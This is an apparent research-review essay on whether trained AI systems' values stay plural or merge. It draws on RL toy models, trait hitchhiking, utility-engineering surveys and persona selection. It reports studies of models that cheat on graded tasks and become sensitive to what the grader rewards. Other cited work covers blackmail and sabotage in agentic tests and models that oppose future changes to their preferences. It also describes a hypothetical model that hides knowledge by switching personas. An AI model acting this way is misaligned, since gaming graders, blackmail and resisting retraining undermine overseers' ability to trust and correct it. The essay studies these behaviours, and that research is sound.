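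The theorems are not evidence that real networks contain coalitions. Many networks add up scores for each possible output and convert the totals into probabilities, and if several parts contribute to those scores, the result has the form of a logarithmic pool. But Lee, Kondor and Ngo also show that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into as many different members as we like, so the existence of a split is not evidence of how a network works. They say that the members need not correspond to any circuit or recognisable personality in a trained model.

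The same caution applies to their account of the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make a hostile character easier to bring out. They prove that if a benevolent component gains enough weight while the model's overall behaviour hardly changes, some opposed component must gain weight too, unless other benevolent components lose it. This is because something must offset the first component's gain to keep the overall behaviour nearly the same. When training changes that behaviour substantially, the theorem no longer requires an offset.

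### What keeps a coalition together

A coalition needs some way to hold its members to what they agreed. Genomes have fair meiosis and suppressors, but a mind may have to rely on the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose the two-member committee faces its choice repeatedly, and a broken promise ends the agreement for good. A member that vetoes an unwelcome offer gains 1 now and loses an expected 1 on every later occasion. If the probability of another occasion is always $\delta$, keeping the promise pays when

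$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 1,$$

that is, when another occasion is at least as likely as not. If breaking the promise once would bring 10 and the later occasions stayed the same, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.91. A coalition is thus most secure in frequent, modest conflicts, and most at risk in a rare decision with very high stakes. Ngo hopes for a more general kind of self-trust, in which an agent keeps its earlier selves' commitments because it wants its later selves to keep its own.

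Private information also favours coalitions over mergers, because the parties may misreport the utility functions that a merger would average. Two AIs could reduce this problem by jointly supervising the construction of a successor, so that both know which program it runs. Ngo answered that this helps only if the program contains an explicit utility function, which a neural network may not. An AI might also change itself to want more cake before anyone checked, so that its demand would be sincere. Merging is easier for shards than for Alice and Bob, because shards share a world model and so have less private information, and a shard as simple as a thermostat can't plan a lie. But the world model may represent the shards poorly, in which case the agent would merge values it had misunderstood.

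Limits on self-modification make it harder for an agent's values to merge or for one value to take over permanently, so the values are more likely to stay separate. But the same limits make agreements between the values harder to enforce, so the values may remain in conflict.

Finally, reaching an agreement takes effort. Twenty kinds of yes-or-no decision allow more than a million different policies, so an agent can't compare them all one by one. Procedures are easier to agree on than policies, but using them also takes effort, and an organization in which everyone has a say in every decision can become slow and quarrelsome. Some conflicts aren't worth settling, much as weak distorters can persist in genomes. Someone who feels torn about dessert a few times a year, for example, has little to gain from working out how to weigh sweets against health.

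## What further training does to competing values

Developers can keep training a network, which changes its values directly and may prevent them from ever bargaining. A network could begin another month of reinforcement learning with a dozen shards in a stable coalition and end it with some much stronger and others weaker. Training responds to reward, so its effect on the number of values depends on which differences between them affect the reward.

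### Motives that earn the same reward

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model. It treats training as selection among cognitive patterns. These are recurring ways of thinking that lead to actions, and examples include wanting to please the user and trying to work out what a test checks. A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to reinforce it. To predict an AI's motives, we look for the patterns that cause the actions in training that most increase those patterns' later influence.

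Very different motives can do equally well by this standard. Suppose training rewards an AI for code that passes a set of tests. One AI wants high reward for its own sake. Another wants power in the distant future, and performs well so that its developers will deploy it unchanged. A third has separate drives to please users, pass tests and write tidy code, which together happen to fit the training tasks. If all three write the same code, they get the same reward. A mixture of motives can therefore be as fit as a single one, and selection on behaviour gives no reason to expect either.

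Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several similar things an AI might aim at, and that some of the others are at least as plausible. The differences matter after training. An AI that wants power would probably disable the systems that monitor it if given the chance, while an AI with a mixture of drives may have no drive that favours doing so.

The model also leaves out reflection. An AI's thinking about its own values might change them more than selection does.

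### How an early lead grows

In the toy model with two plans, equal rewards left both shards as they were. The result is different if there is also a third plan that does worse. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* analyses a network that chooses among three responses. In each small step of training, the strength of response $i$ changes in proportion to

$$p_i\,(R_i - \bar R),$$

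where $p_i$ is the probability of the response, $R_i$ is its reward and $\bar R$ is the average reward.

Suppose two responses succeed and earn a reward of 1, and a third fails and earns 0. The network gives the successful ones probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, so the average reward is 0.4. Both earn 0.6 more than the average, but the more common one gains 0.18 in strength and the rarer one only 0.06, because the network produces it less often. After one step of size 1, the ratio of their probabilities rises from 3 to about 3.4. Geodesic proved that this ratio keeps rising under continuous training as long as the failing response has some probability left.

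The growth slows as the network masters the task. When failures make up 1% of responses, a success scores only 0.01 above the average, so the probabilities of the two successful responses hardly change. A minority motive that lasts until then could survive much more training on the same task.

By contrast, two equally fit alleles multiply by the same factor, so their ratio changes only by chance. This form of training therefore tends to consolidate motives that natural selection would keep in the same proportions.

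Chance also matters in training, because a real run learns from a limited sample of responses. In Geodesic's simulations, many runs that began with the two successful responses equally likely ended up strongly favouring one or the other. Larger samples and smaller steps made the runs more alike.

The same mathematics applies when the competitors are motives instead of responses. Geodesic simulated an aligned motive and a misaligned one that led to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The runs looked identical during training, but only the run where the aligned motive started out stronger led to good behaviour in new situations.

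An early lead can also delay a better-rewarded strategy from taking over. Suppose honest attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average, because some tasks are too hard, and cheating always earns 1. If the network is honest 30% of the time, cheats 5% of the time and otherwise fails, the average reward is 0.29. Honesty then gains about 0.15 in strength and cheating about 0.04. Once the network is honest 95% of the time and cheats the other 5%, the average reward is 0.81, so honesty loses strength and cheating gains it. In this model, enough training always leads to the strategy with the highest reward.

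These are simple simulations of a single task, and Geodesic cautions that language models may behave differently. It also suggests that several motives might remain jointly responsible for the same action, in which case no single motive would explain it.

### Traits that spread with success

Training can strengthen a trait that the reward doesn't measure if the trait tends to occur in successful answers. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this trait hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation. They treat a model's possible answers as the population, and define an answer's relative fitness as its probability after a training update divided by its probability before. If we can recognise the trait from the answer itself, the trait's average changes only through its covariance with this relative fitness.

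Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Fifty follow a hint in the question, and 40 of those are correct. The other 50 ignore the hint, and 20 of those are correct. An update then makes each correct answer 10% more likely and each wrong one 15% less likely. The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 52.5%, although the reward depends only on whether answers are correct.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with an answer supposedly suggested by another person. The share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90% across training runs. After 100 updates, the models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. The sum of the covariances over the updates closely matched the measured change.

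A simpler simulation included a trait that was correlated with the quality of an answer but had no effect on the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. A part of a network could plausibly grow in the same way, through successes it didn't cause, which would make it more like a gene faction. The arithmetic experiment is a weaker example, because following a hint that is right half the time works better than guessing among four options.

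### Why varied training may favour one strategy

So far, training has rewarded the competing motives on one kind of task. When training covers many kinds, a motive can gain an advantage by being useful in most of them, as the power-shard did.

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, uses this idea to explain when a model might come to seek reward. It separates attempts in which the model reasons about how the task will be graded from attempts in which it doesn't. For each training environment, the post's toy model tracks how often the model reasons about grading and how successful it is with and without that reasoning. Whichever approach the model uses more improves faster, because it gets more practice.

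With only one environment, reasoning about the grader can win if it works better from the start or if it improves quickly. With more environments, the model can also carry over what it learns in one to the others. A trick for sorting a particular kind of list won't help much with a chess puzzle, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards could help with both. In the simulations, a model that rarely reasoned about reward at first still came to do so habitually if its training was varied enough. The rarer the reasoning was at the start, the more varied the training had to be.

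Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose training covers $n$ settings, and in each one a general strategy competes with a specialist that works only there. The general strategy starts 6 log-odds behind (log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds), so the network initially picks it about once for every 400 times it picks the specialist. Training provides a total gain of 10, which the settings share equally. Each specialist gains $10/n$, while the general strategy benefits from every setting and gains the full 10. It leads when

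$$10\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) > 6.$$

The left side is 5 for two settings and about 6.7 for three, so the general strategy leads with three settings but not with two. The network picks it 27% of the time with two settings, 66% with three and 95% with ten. But if the general strategy started more than 10 log-odds behind, this amount of training could not close the gap, however many settings it included.

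Like the power-shard example, the calculation assumes that strength gained in one setting carries over fully to the others. If only a fraction $f$ of the gain carries over, the left side becomes $10f(1-1/n)$. At $f = 0.8$ the general strategy needs five settings to lead, and at $f = 0.5$ it never leads. Shard theory describes values as most active in situations like those in which they formed, which suggests that only part of the gain would carry over. The case for consolidation through varied training therefore depends on how context-bound values are, which researchers can measure.

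Teun van der Weij and co-authors reach a similar conclusion in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, trait selection decomposition, measures how much each training pressure contributes to a trait becoming more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. They checked the framework against several training pipelines and models.

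The general strategy need not be reward-seeking. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments but has nothing to do with seeking reward. A sincere wish to do what the user asked is also useful in almost any task, so varied training could favour that too. The same reader doubted that reward-seeking would win if it depended on local skills, because the network could develop those skills further instead. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that practising a task without thinking about reward does not improve the model's performance when it does think about reward.

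Varied training favours strategies that do well in many tasks, just as recombination favours alleles that do well in many genetic backgrounds. But a general strategy can take over the tasks that specialised strategies handled, whereas an allele that works well with many other genes leaves the genes at other loci in place, performing their own functions.

### Whose preferences a model follows

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether reinforcement learning strengthens one such general motive, reward-seeking. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model may doubt a claim about the grader in its instructions, so they changed its beliefs by training it on invented news articles, papers and textbooks that treated the claim as true.

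They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is the difference between the two copies in how often they use that style. If the first copy used it 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. Without the opposing authority, a model might adopt the grader's style only because it assumed that users wanted it too.

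The researchers applied this test to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at stages of a single training run for capabilities, with no safety training. On three harmless choices of coding style, the grader gap tended to rise from early copies to late ones. Gaps between other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. So the model was becoming more sensitive to the grader in particular rather than to authority in general.

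They also tested honesty. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The early copy behaved much the same whatever it believed about the grader, but the late copy's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

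Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose inclinations they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to get reward by cheating. That version's average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A second model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's judgement that it had learned cheating less thoroughly.

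In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Reinforcement learning seems to sometimes, but not always, make a model more sensitive to its grader. The studies don't show whether the amount or variety of training explains the difference.

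A stronger concern for the grader may also coexist with other values. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment that Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude, the company's model, on the worst training environments they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks. But it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, and it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to cheating or grading. It did worse on those tests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

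This looks like a large shard with a specific trigger. After training on many tasks, the model cheated generally, but only on tasks it saw as graded, and its other values still controlled what it did elsewhere. The result supports lasting pluralism, but a fragile kind, because a few words about grading could change which values prevailed.

### What survives a second round of training

An experiment with simple agents shows that values from an early stage of training can last through a later one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small networks to find an object in a maze. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, which made 12 possible goals. Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps. Others went on to train on a second goal for another 3 million, without access to the first. The main comparison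 involved 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals, made 276 pairs, and each agent had 100 attempts at each pair. Although training had never required the agents to choose between objects, the researchers could summarise an agent's choices fairly well by giving each object a score, like a chess player's rating. Using scores based on three quarters of the pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often in 89.73% of the rest.

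Agents trained on one goal and then another kept valuing features of the first goal, even those the second lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, but they valued the second goal's new feature much less than they would have if the goals had shared nothing, so reversing the order of training could substantially change an agent's final preferences.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that gives each colour and shape a value. An object is worth the sum of its features' values, and training on an object raises those values until the sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose the level is 4, all values start at zero, and colour and shape are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross 2 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, it is already worth 2 because of its colour, so training adds 1 to red and 1 to diamond. Diamond ends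 up with half the value it would have had from training only on red diamonds.

The agent can still prefer the old goal after further training. In this example red is now worth 3, cross 2 and diamond 1, so a red cross scores 5 and a red diamond 4. If a maze contained both, the agent would pick the cross in about 73% of the cases in which it reached either. The second stage didn't teach the agent to value crosses less, because it never encountered one. Training in mazes that contained both objects, with a reward only for the diamond, would presumably have changed this.

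Ngo's comparison with chlorophyll genes suggested that early values last because later ones depend on them. A simpler explanation for the mazes is that later training didn't act against the early values. The agents also show how a fairly consistent ranking can contain several values. A score that adds up the values of red, cross and diamond is much like a compromise utility function, although no bargaining produced it.

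The full model used 57 shared settings to describe 298 agents, including some that had trained with irrelevant objects in the maze. A version that Brown and Young fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of those with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. All the agents used the same kind of network and training method, with one run for each. Researchers have yet to test whether a language model's values persist in the same way.

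### Conflicts too small for selection to remove

Even extensive training may not eliminate conflict between an agent's values when that conflict reduces its reward. *Fruit of Preterition*, a 2026 essay by a researcher whom Ngo mentored, argues that selection falls well short of removing such conflict. Its theory, coalitional Darwinism, treats an organism as a coalition of parts that once reproduced separately and now mostly reproduce together. On this theory, some conflict persists among the parts because selection on the whole organism is too noisy to remove it.

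The noise comes from chance differences in how many offspring individuals leave. In a population of effective size $N$, selection reliably favours a variant with a fitness advantage $s$ only if $sN$ is at least about 1. An advantage of one in 10,000 matters a great deal in a population of a million, but in a population of 1,000 which variant spreads is mostly luck.

Now suppose that a change in one part raises that part's own fitness by $s$ and lowers the fitness of the whole by $rs$, where $r$ is the harm to the whole per unit of gain. Selection among the parts can favour the change only if $s$ is at least $1/N_{\text{sub}}$, where $N_{\text{sub}}$ is the effective number of competing parts. Selection among the wholes, whose effective number is $N_{\text{agent}}$, can't reliably remove the change if $rs$ is at most $1/N_{\text{agent}}$. Together these conditions give

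$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{sub}}} \le s \le \frac{1}{r\,N_{\text{agent}}}.$$

Suppose there are a million parts and 10,000 wholes, and $r$ is 0.1. The lower limit is then 0.000001 and the upper limit is 0.001. A change that gives a part an advantage of 0.0001 falls between these limits. The advantage is 100 times the minimum that selection among the parts requires, but the harm to the whole is 0.00001, a tenth of the minimum that selection among the wholes can reliably act on.

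With 10,000 of each and an $r$ of 2, $s$ would have to be above 0.0001 and below 0.00005, which is impossible. Any advantage large enough to be favoured by selection among the parts also harms the wholes enough for selection among them to act against it.

According to the essay, selection among wholes is probably weaker than selection among parts, because one organism contains many parts and often reproduces more slowly than they could alone. The window therefore tends to be open unless $r$ is large. When power is spread evenly over a great many parts, $r$ is tiny because each part can do little harm, but when each part has something like a veto, $r$ is close to 1 and the whole needs much stricter policing.

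In Scott and West's models, weak distorters persist because suppressing them does more harm than tolerating them. Here a conflict can persist even if suppression does no harm, because the conflict's effect is too small to distinguish from noise. The author adds that such conflicts can be useful in the long run, since they maintain variety for later selection to act on. For example, introns, stretches of DNA whose copies cells cut out of a gene's message before using it, probably began as parasites that could splice themselves out, and some of the cell's own splicing machinery may descend from them. On this view, stronger optimization removes a conflict only when the conflict does enough harm to matter, so it doesn't steadily make an agent more coherent.

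The author had not yet derived the extension to neural networks and planned to do so in a later post. Training does have a comparable source of noise, because it estimates the value of a behaviour from a limited number of attempts. Suppose a conflict between two shards lowers a model's success rate from 80% to 79.9%. The expected difference would be as large as its standard error only after about 320,000 attempts with the conflict and another 320,000 without it. Training could easily miss such a conflict, especially if it arose only in rare situations.

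The lower limit is harder to apply to shards. It assumes that parts compete in a way that rewards harming the whole, but shards do not reproduce separately, so they cannot compete this way. Noise could therefore explain why a network keeps existing minor conflicts, but not why selection would create new ones.

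## How unified the goals of trained networks are

Researchers can measure how unified a network's goals are by observing its behaviour, asking what it prefers, or examining its internal activity. These methods can give different results. A model could rank options consistently in a questionnaire but act on different motives in different settings, and two motives could coexist inside a network without showing in its behaviour.

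### A network that looked for cheese

An early study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), examined both the behaviour and the internal activity of a network that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to reach cheese in a maze. (Turner's evidence for situational shards came from a network of this kind.) In training, the cheese was always in a block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the corner led to almost the same place. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes, to the corner in others, and to neither in the rest.

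Mini and colleagues tested whether the network chose between the cheese and the corner at random. In about 5,000 mazes, they found the square where the routes to the two separate. They then tried to predict the network's choice from the distance between the corner and the cheese, the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, and the number of steps from that square to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The maze therefore partly determines which goal the network pursues.

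An agent with one utility function could produce some of this pattern. If it placed fixed values on the cheese and the corner and disliked walking, it would also go for the cheese mainly when the cheese was near. But it would care only about the number of steps, since it can't walk through walls. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. This fits a cheese-shard that nearby cheese activates, and it is closest to the outcome of standing conflict. The finding mostly held in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in different regions.

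The researchers also looked for the mechanism. About halfway through, the network's activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of them, activity was high where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced their activity with activity recorded in a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the network's most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's location.

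Changing one of the 32,768 activations at this stage often sent the network to a different part of the maze, past the real cheese. Moving the actual cheese redirected the network more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several context-dependent goals and several internal representations of the cheese. They found circuits for the cheese but not for the corner, so it is still unclear how the two goals compete inside the network.

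This is good evidence that training can produce more than one goal, but poor evidence that those goals would last in a more capable agent. The network has only 3.5 million parameters and can't think about its goals or edit itself, so it had no way to reach a values handshake or adopt a simpler value. Training also put little pressure on it to resolve the conflict, because the cheese and the corner were never far apart.

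### Whether stated preferences fit one utility function

Language models can answer questions about far more outcomes than a maze offers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, sampled the answers repeatedly, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

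They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome $i$ has a utility that varies around an average $m_i$ with variance $v_i$, and the model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that the researchers held back, the model's answers resemble those of an agent with a single scale of value and some noise.

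The fit improved steadily with model size. Larger models were also more decisive, and their preferences formed fewer cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A). Three choices made by coin toss would form a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time. Larger models also valued gambles at closer to the average value of their possible results, as expected-utility maximization requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

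These are all stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This is evidence about mechanism, but it is weaker than evidence from an edit that changes behaviour, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use in its decisions.

A good fit to one utility function could result from compromise, takeover or absorption, or from none of these. The utilities of different models also grew more alike with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. Models might therefore learn a fairly consistent ranking of outcomes from human writing, without competing values having to merge first.

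The method can also hide inconsistency. If a model always chooses the option listed first, its answers split evenly across the two orders, and the analysis treats it as indifferent between the outcomes. Averaging over both orders is reasonable for measuring which outcome the model prefers, but it hides an effect of context on the model's choices. The questionnaire also tests the model in only one context. A better test for shards would fit one utility function to a model's choices while it writes code and another while it comforts a grieving user, then compare the two.

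Some evidence already suggests that a model's apparent preferences depend on how the question is worded. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the researchers note that it may deny this preference if asked directly. If a single utility function governed both kinds of answer, they would agree unless the model were hiding its preferences.

Another result is evidence against a single consistent agent. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later. As models grew, a hyperbolic curve described their choices better and an exponential curve described them worse. People discount the future in a similar way, and it can lead them to change their minds. Suppose an agent values a payment after $t$ months at $1/(1+0.1t)$ of its amount. It values $1,500 in six months at about $940, so it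 takes $1,000 now. But if both payments are two years further away, it values the $1,500 at $375 and the $1,000 at $294, so it prefers to wait for the $1,500. Two years later it will want to reverse that decision. Mazeika and colleagues always offered the $1,000 immediately, so they didn't test whether models reverse their choices in this way.

Larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences reversed in the future, especially their strongest ones. This resembles Ngo's conservatism. If models acted on this opposition, they would resist further training, and perhaps also the replacement of their values with a simpler value. The researchers caution that the answers do not show models actively resisting change.

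### Whether capable models fail consistently

An agent that pursues one wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether the mistakes of language models are like this. They ran each model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an error-incoherence of 0.

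The tasks included science questions, software problems and questions about AI risk, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took longer to reason about. Those questions may simply have been harder, so the researchers also divided the attempts at each question into shorter and longer ones. The longer attempts were more incoherent even though the two groups did about equally well. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked one of the questions about its disconnection.

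Model size had a mixed effect on coherence. In Qwen3, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, errors on easy questions became less incoherent as the models grew. Errors on the hardest questions seemed to become more incoherent, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

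Error-incoherence can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. The researchers scored the software problems by unit tests, which are checks that the code either passes or fails. If a model passes a test with probability $p$, its expected error is $1-p$, which splits into a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. The error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the expected error, is therefore $p$. When the model improves from passing half the time to passing 90% of the time, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The comparison of shorter and longer attempts is more convincing, because their success rates were similar.

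The study measures behaviour, and a model can behave inconsistently without having competing values, for example if it pursues a single goal clumsily. An agent with several shards could also answer each question the same way every time, if that question always activated the same shard, even though its goals differed between situations. The results are therefore evidence against a single goal pursued reliably, but they cannot distinguish lasting conflict between values from a single goal pursued unreliably.

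Combining repeated attempts can also make a divided agent look unified. Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Suppose a model acts on one value in 60% of its attempts and on another in 40%. If it made 101 attempts and followed the majority, it would act on the first value about 98% of the time, even though its values hadn't changed. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent often can't do this in the real world, because it can't undo its first action and try again.

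They also warn against concluding that capable models won't pursue wrong goals. The intended answer in their tasks was clear, and they believe that training had not rewarded anything very different. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, bias will dominate as models improve. Much more capable models now exist than the ones they tested, and these may be better at correcting their own errors.

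### How far a trained trait spreads

Values can stay separate more easily if training in one situation has little effect in others. As described earlier, a general strategy can win under varied training only if enough of its strength carries over between settings. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, provide evidence that the effects of training can carry over a good deal. They replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with invented conversations that tested fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and the average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3.

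In a stricter test, the new conversations were all about health, and the resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 other evaluations. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. When the researchers used the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, they found no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations. The choice of reward therefore seems to have mattered more than the subject of the conversations.

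Alignment evaluations measure behaviour, which could reflect one broad concern or several habits that training strengthened together. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between these evaluations was only about 0.11. That is higher than chance would produce, but a model's rank on one evaluation barely predicts its rank on another. The strongest common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15–21% by chance. If a single value had absorbed all the others, we would expect the evaluations to agree much more closely, although measurement error also lowers correlations.

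Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the training. Instructions to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the ordinary model's average score on health evaluations from 0.40 to 0.14, but the new model's only from 0.46 to about 0.34. They also trained models to give bad medical advice. A model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning then did much worse on the main health evaluation and lost 0.46 points on a set of general alignment questions. The new model's health score fell almost as much, but it lost only 0.07 points on the alignment questions. It gave bad medical advice while its other behaviour stayed mostly intact, which looks like lasting pluralism. The comparison does not show that the beneficial traits were responsible, since any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

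Other experiments suggest that what a model learns about the reasons for an action affects how widely it generalises from its training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which an AI could advance its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the examples included more reasoning about ethics.

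Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model itself had nothing to gain or lose. Training on it worked as well as training on a dataset about 28 times larger that imitated the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of alignment. In separate experiments, training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

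Claude may have learned from the advice a principle like the one that replaced the woman's separate rules about helping people. That would be a case of absorption, but the experiments tested only behaviour, so they can't show whether Claude's earlier habits became instances of a principle or a new concern outweighed them.

Other evidence suggests that such spreading is unreliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found this too when they trained directly on situations like those in the test. They trace the original misbehaviour to safety training that was almost entirely chat, which had not prepared the model to act alone with tools. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer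 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

These findings are compatible with those from OpenAI. Training can strengthen a trait in many situations but not all, and the exceptions may be the situations that differ most from training. An average improvement of nine points across evaluations is consistent with behaviour that still depends heavily on context. The narrow effects are stronger evidence than the broad ones that a model will keep several distinct values, since a value that never influences certain decisions can't come to dominate them.

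### Selection of a whole character

Shard theory assumes that training strengthens particular influences on decisions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes training that acts on whole characters. A language model first learns to predict text, and to do that well it has to model the people and fictional characters who appear in it. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI behaves. On this account, an example of good or bad behaviour changes the model's picture of who the Assistant is.

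This would explain a surprising result called emergent misalignment, in which models that learn to write insecure code also express a wish to harm people. Suppose a model initially gives a 90% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 8% to a careless one and 2% to a malicious one. If these characters would write insecure code unprompted 1%, 30% and 50% of the time respectively, a single example of insecure code raises the probability of a malicious Assistant from 2% to 23%. A malicious character has other traits, so the model's behaviour also changes in conversations unrelated to code.

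If the user asks for insecure code in each example, all three programmers might write it, so the example is weak evidence about which one the Assistant is. Researchers have found that adding such a request prevents the wider misalignment. Shard theory alone more naturally predicts that training on insecure code affects behavior in coding and similar situations. It could explain the wider change if the training strengthened something the model already used in many contexts, but the persona account specifies what that is.

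Marks and colleagues cite research that found a feature inside GPT-4o that became more active after training of this kind. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and strengthening or weakening it changes how much the model misbehaves. Other researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters. This direction existed before the Assistant training.

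Selecting one character over others resembles takeover, but the other characters remain. Emotional conversations, for example, can shift a model's internal activity away from the Assistant and make the model behave less like it. The selected character can also have many values. If the Assistant is built from descriptions of people, it may inherit people's conflicts, such as between honesty and kindness. The persona selection model explains why traits change together, but it does not predict whether the selected character will later reduce its values to one.

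A model might also combine characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Training rewards the model for being knowledgeable but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray Alice as a liar, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the model reliably conceals what it knows, although neither character is dishonest. A simple switching rule would make its behaviour look unified, and studying Alice's values alone would not reveal the concealment.

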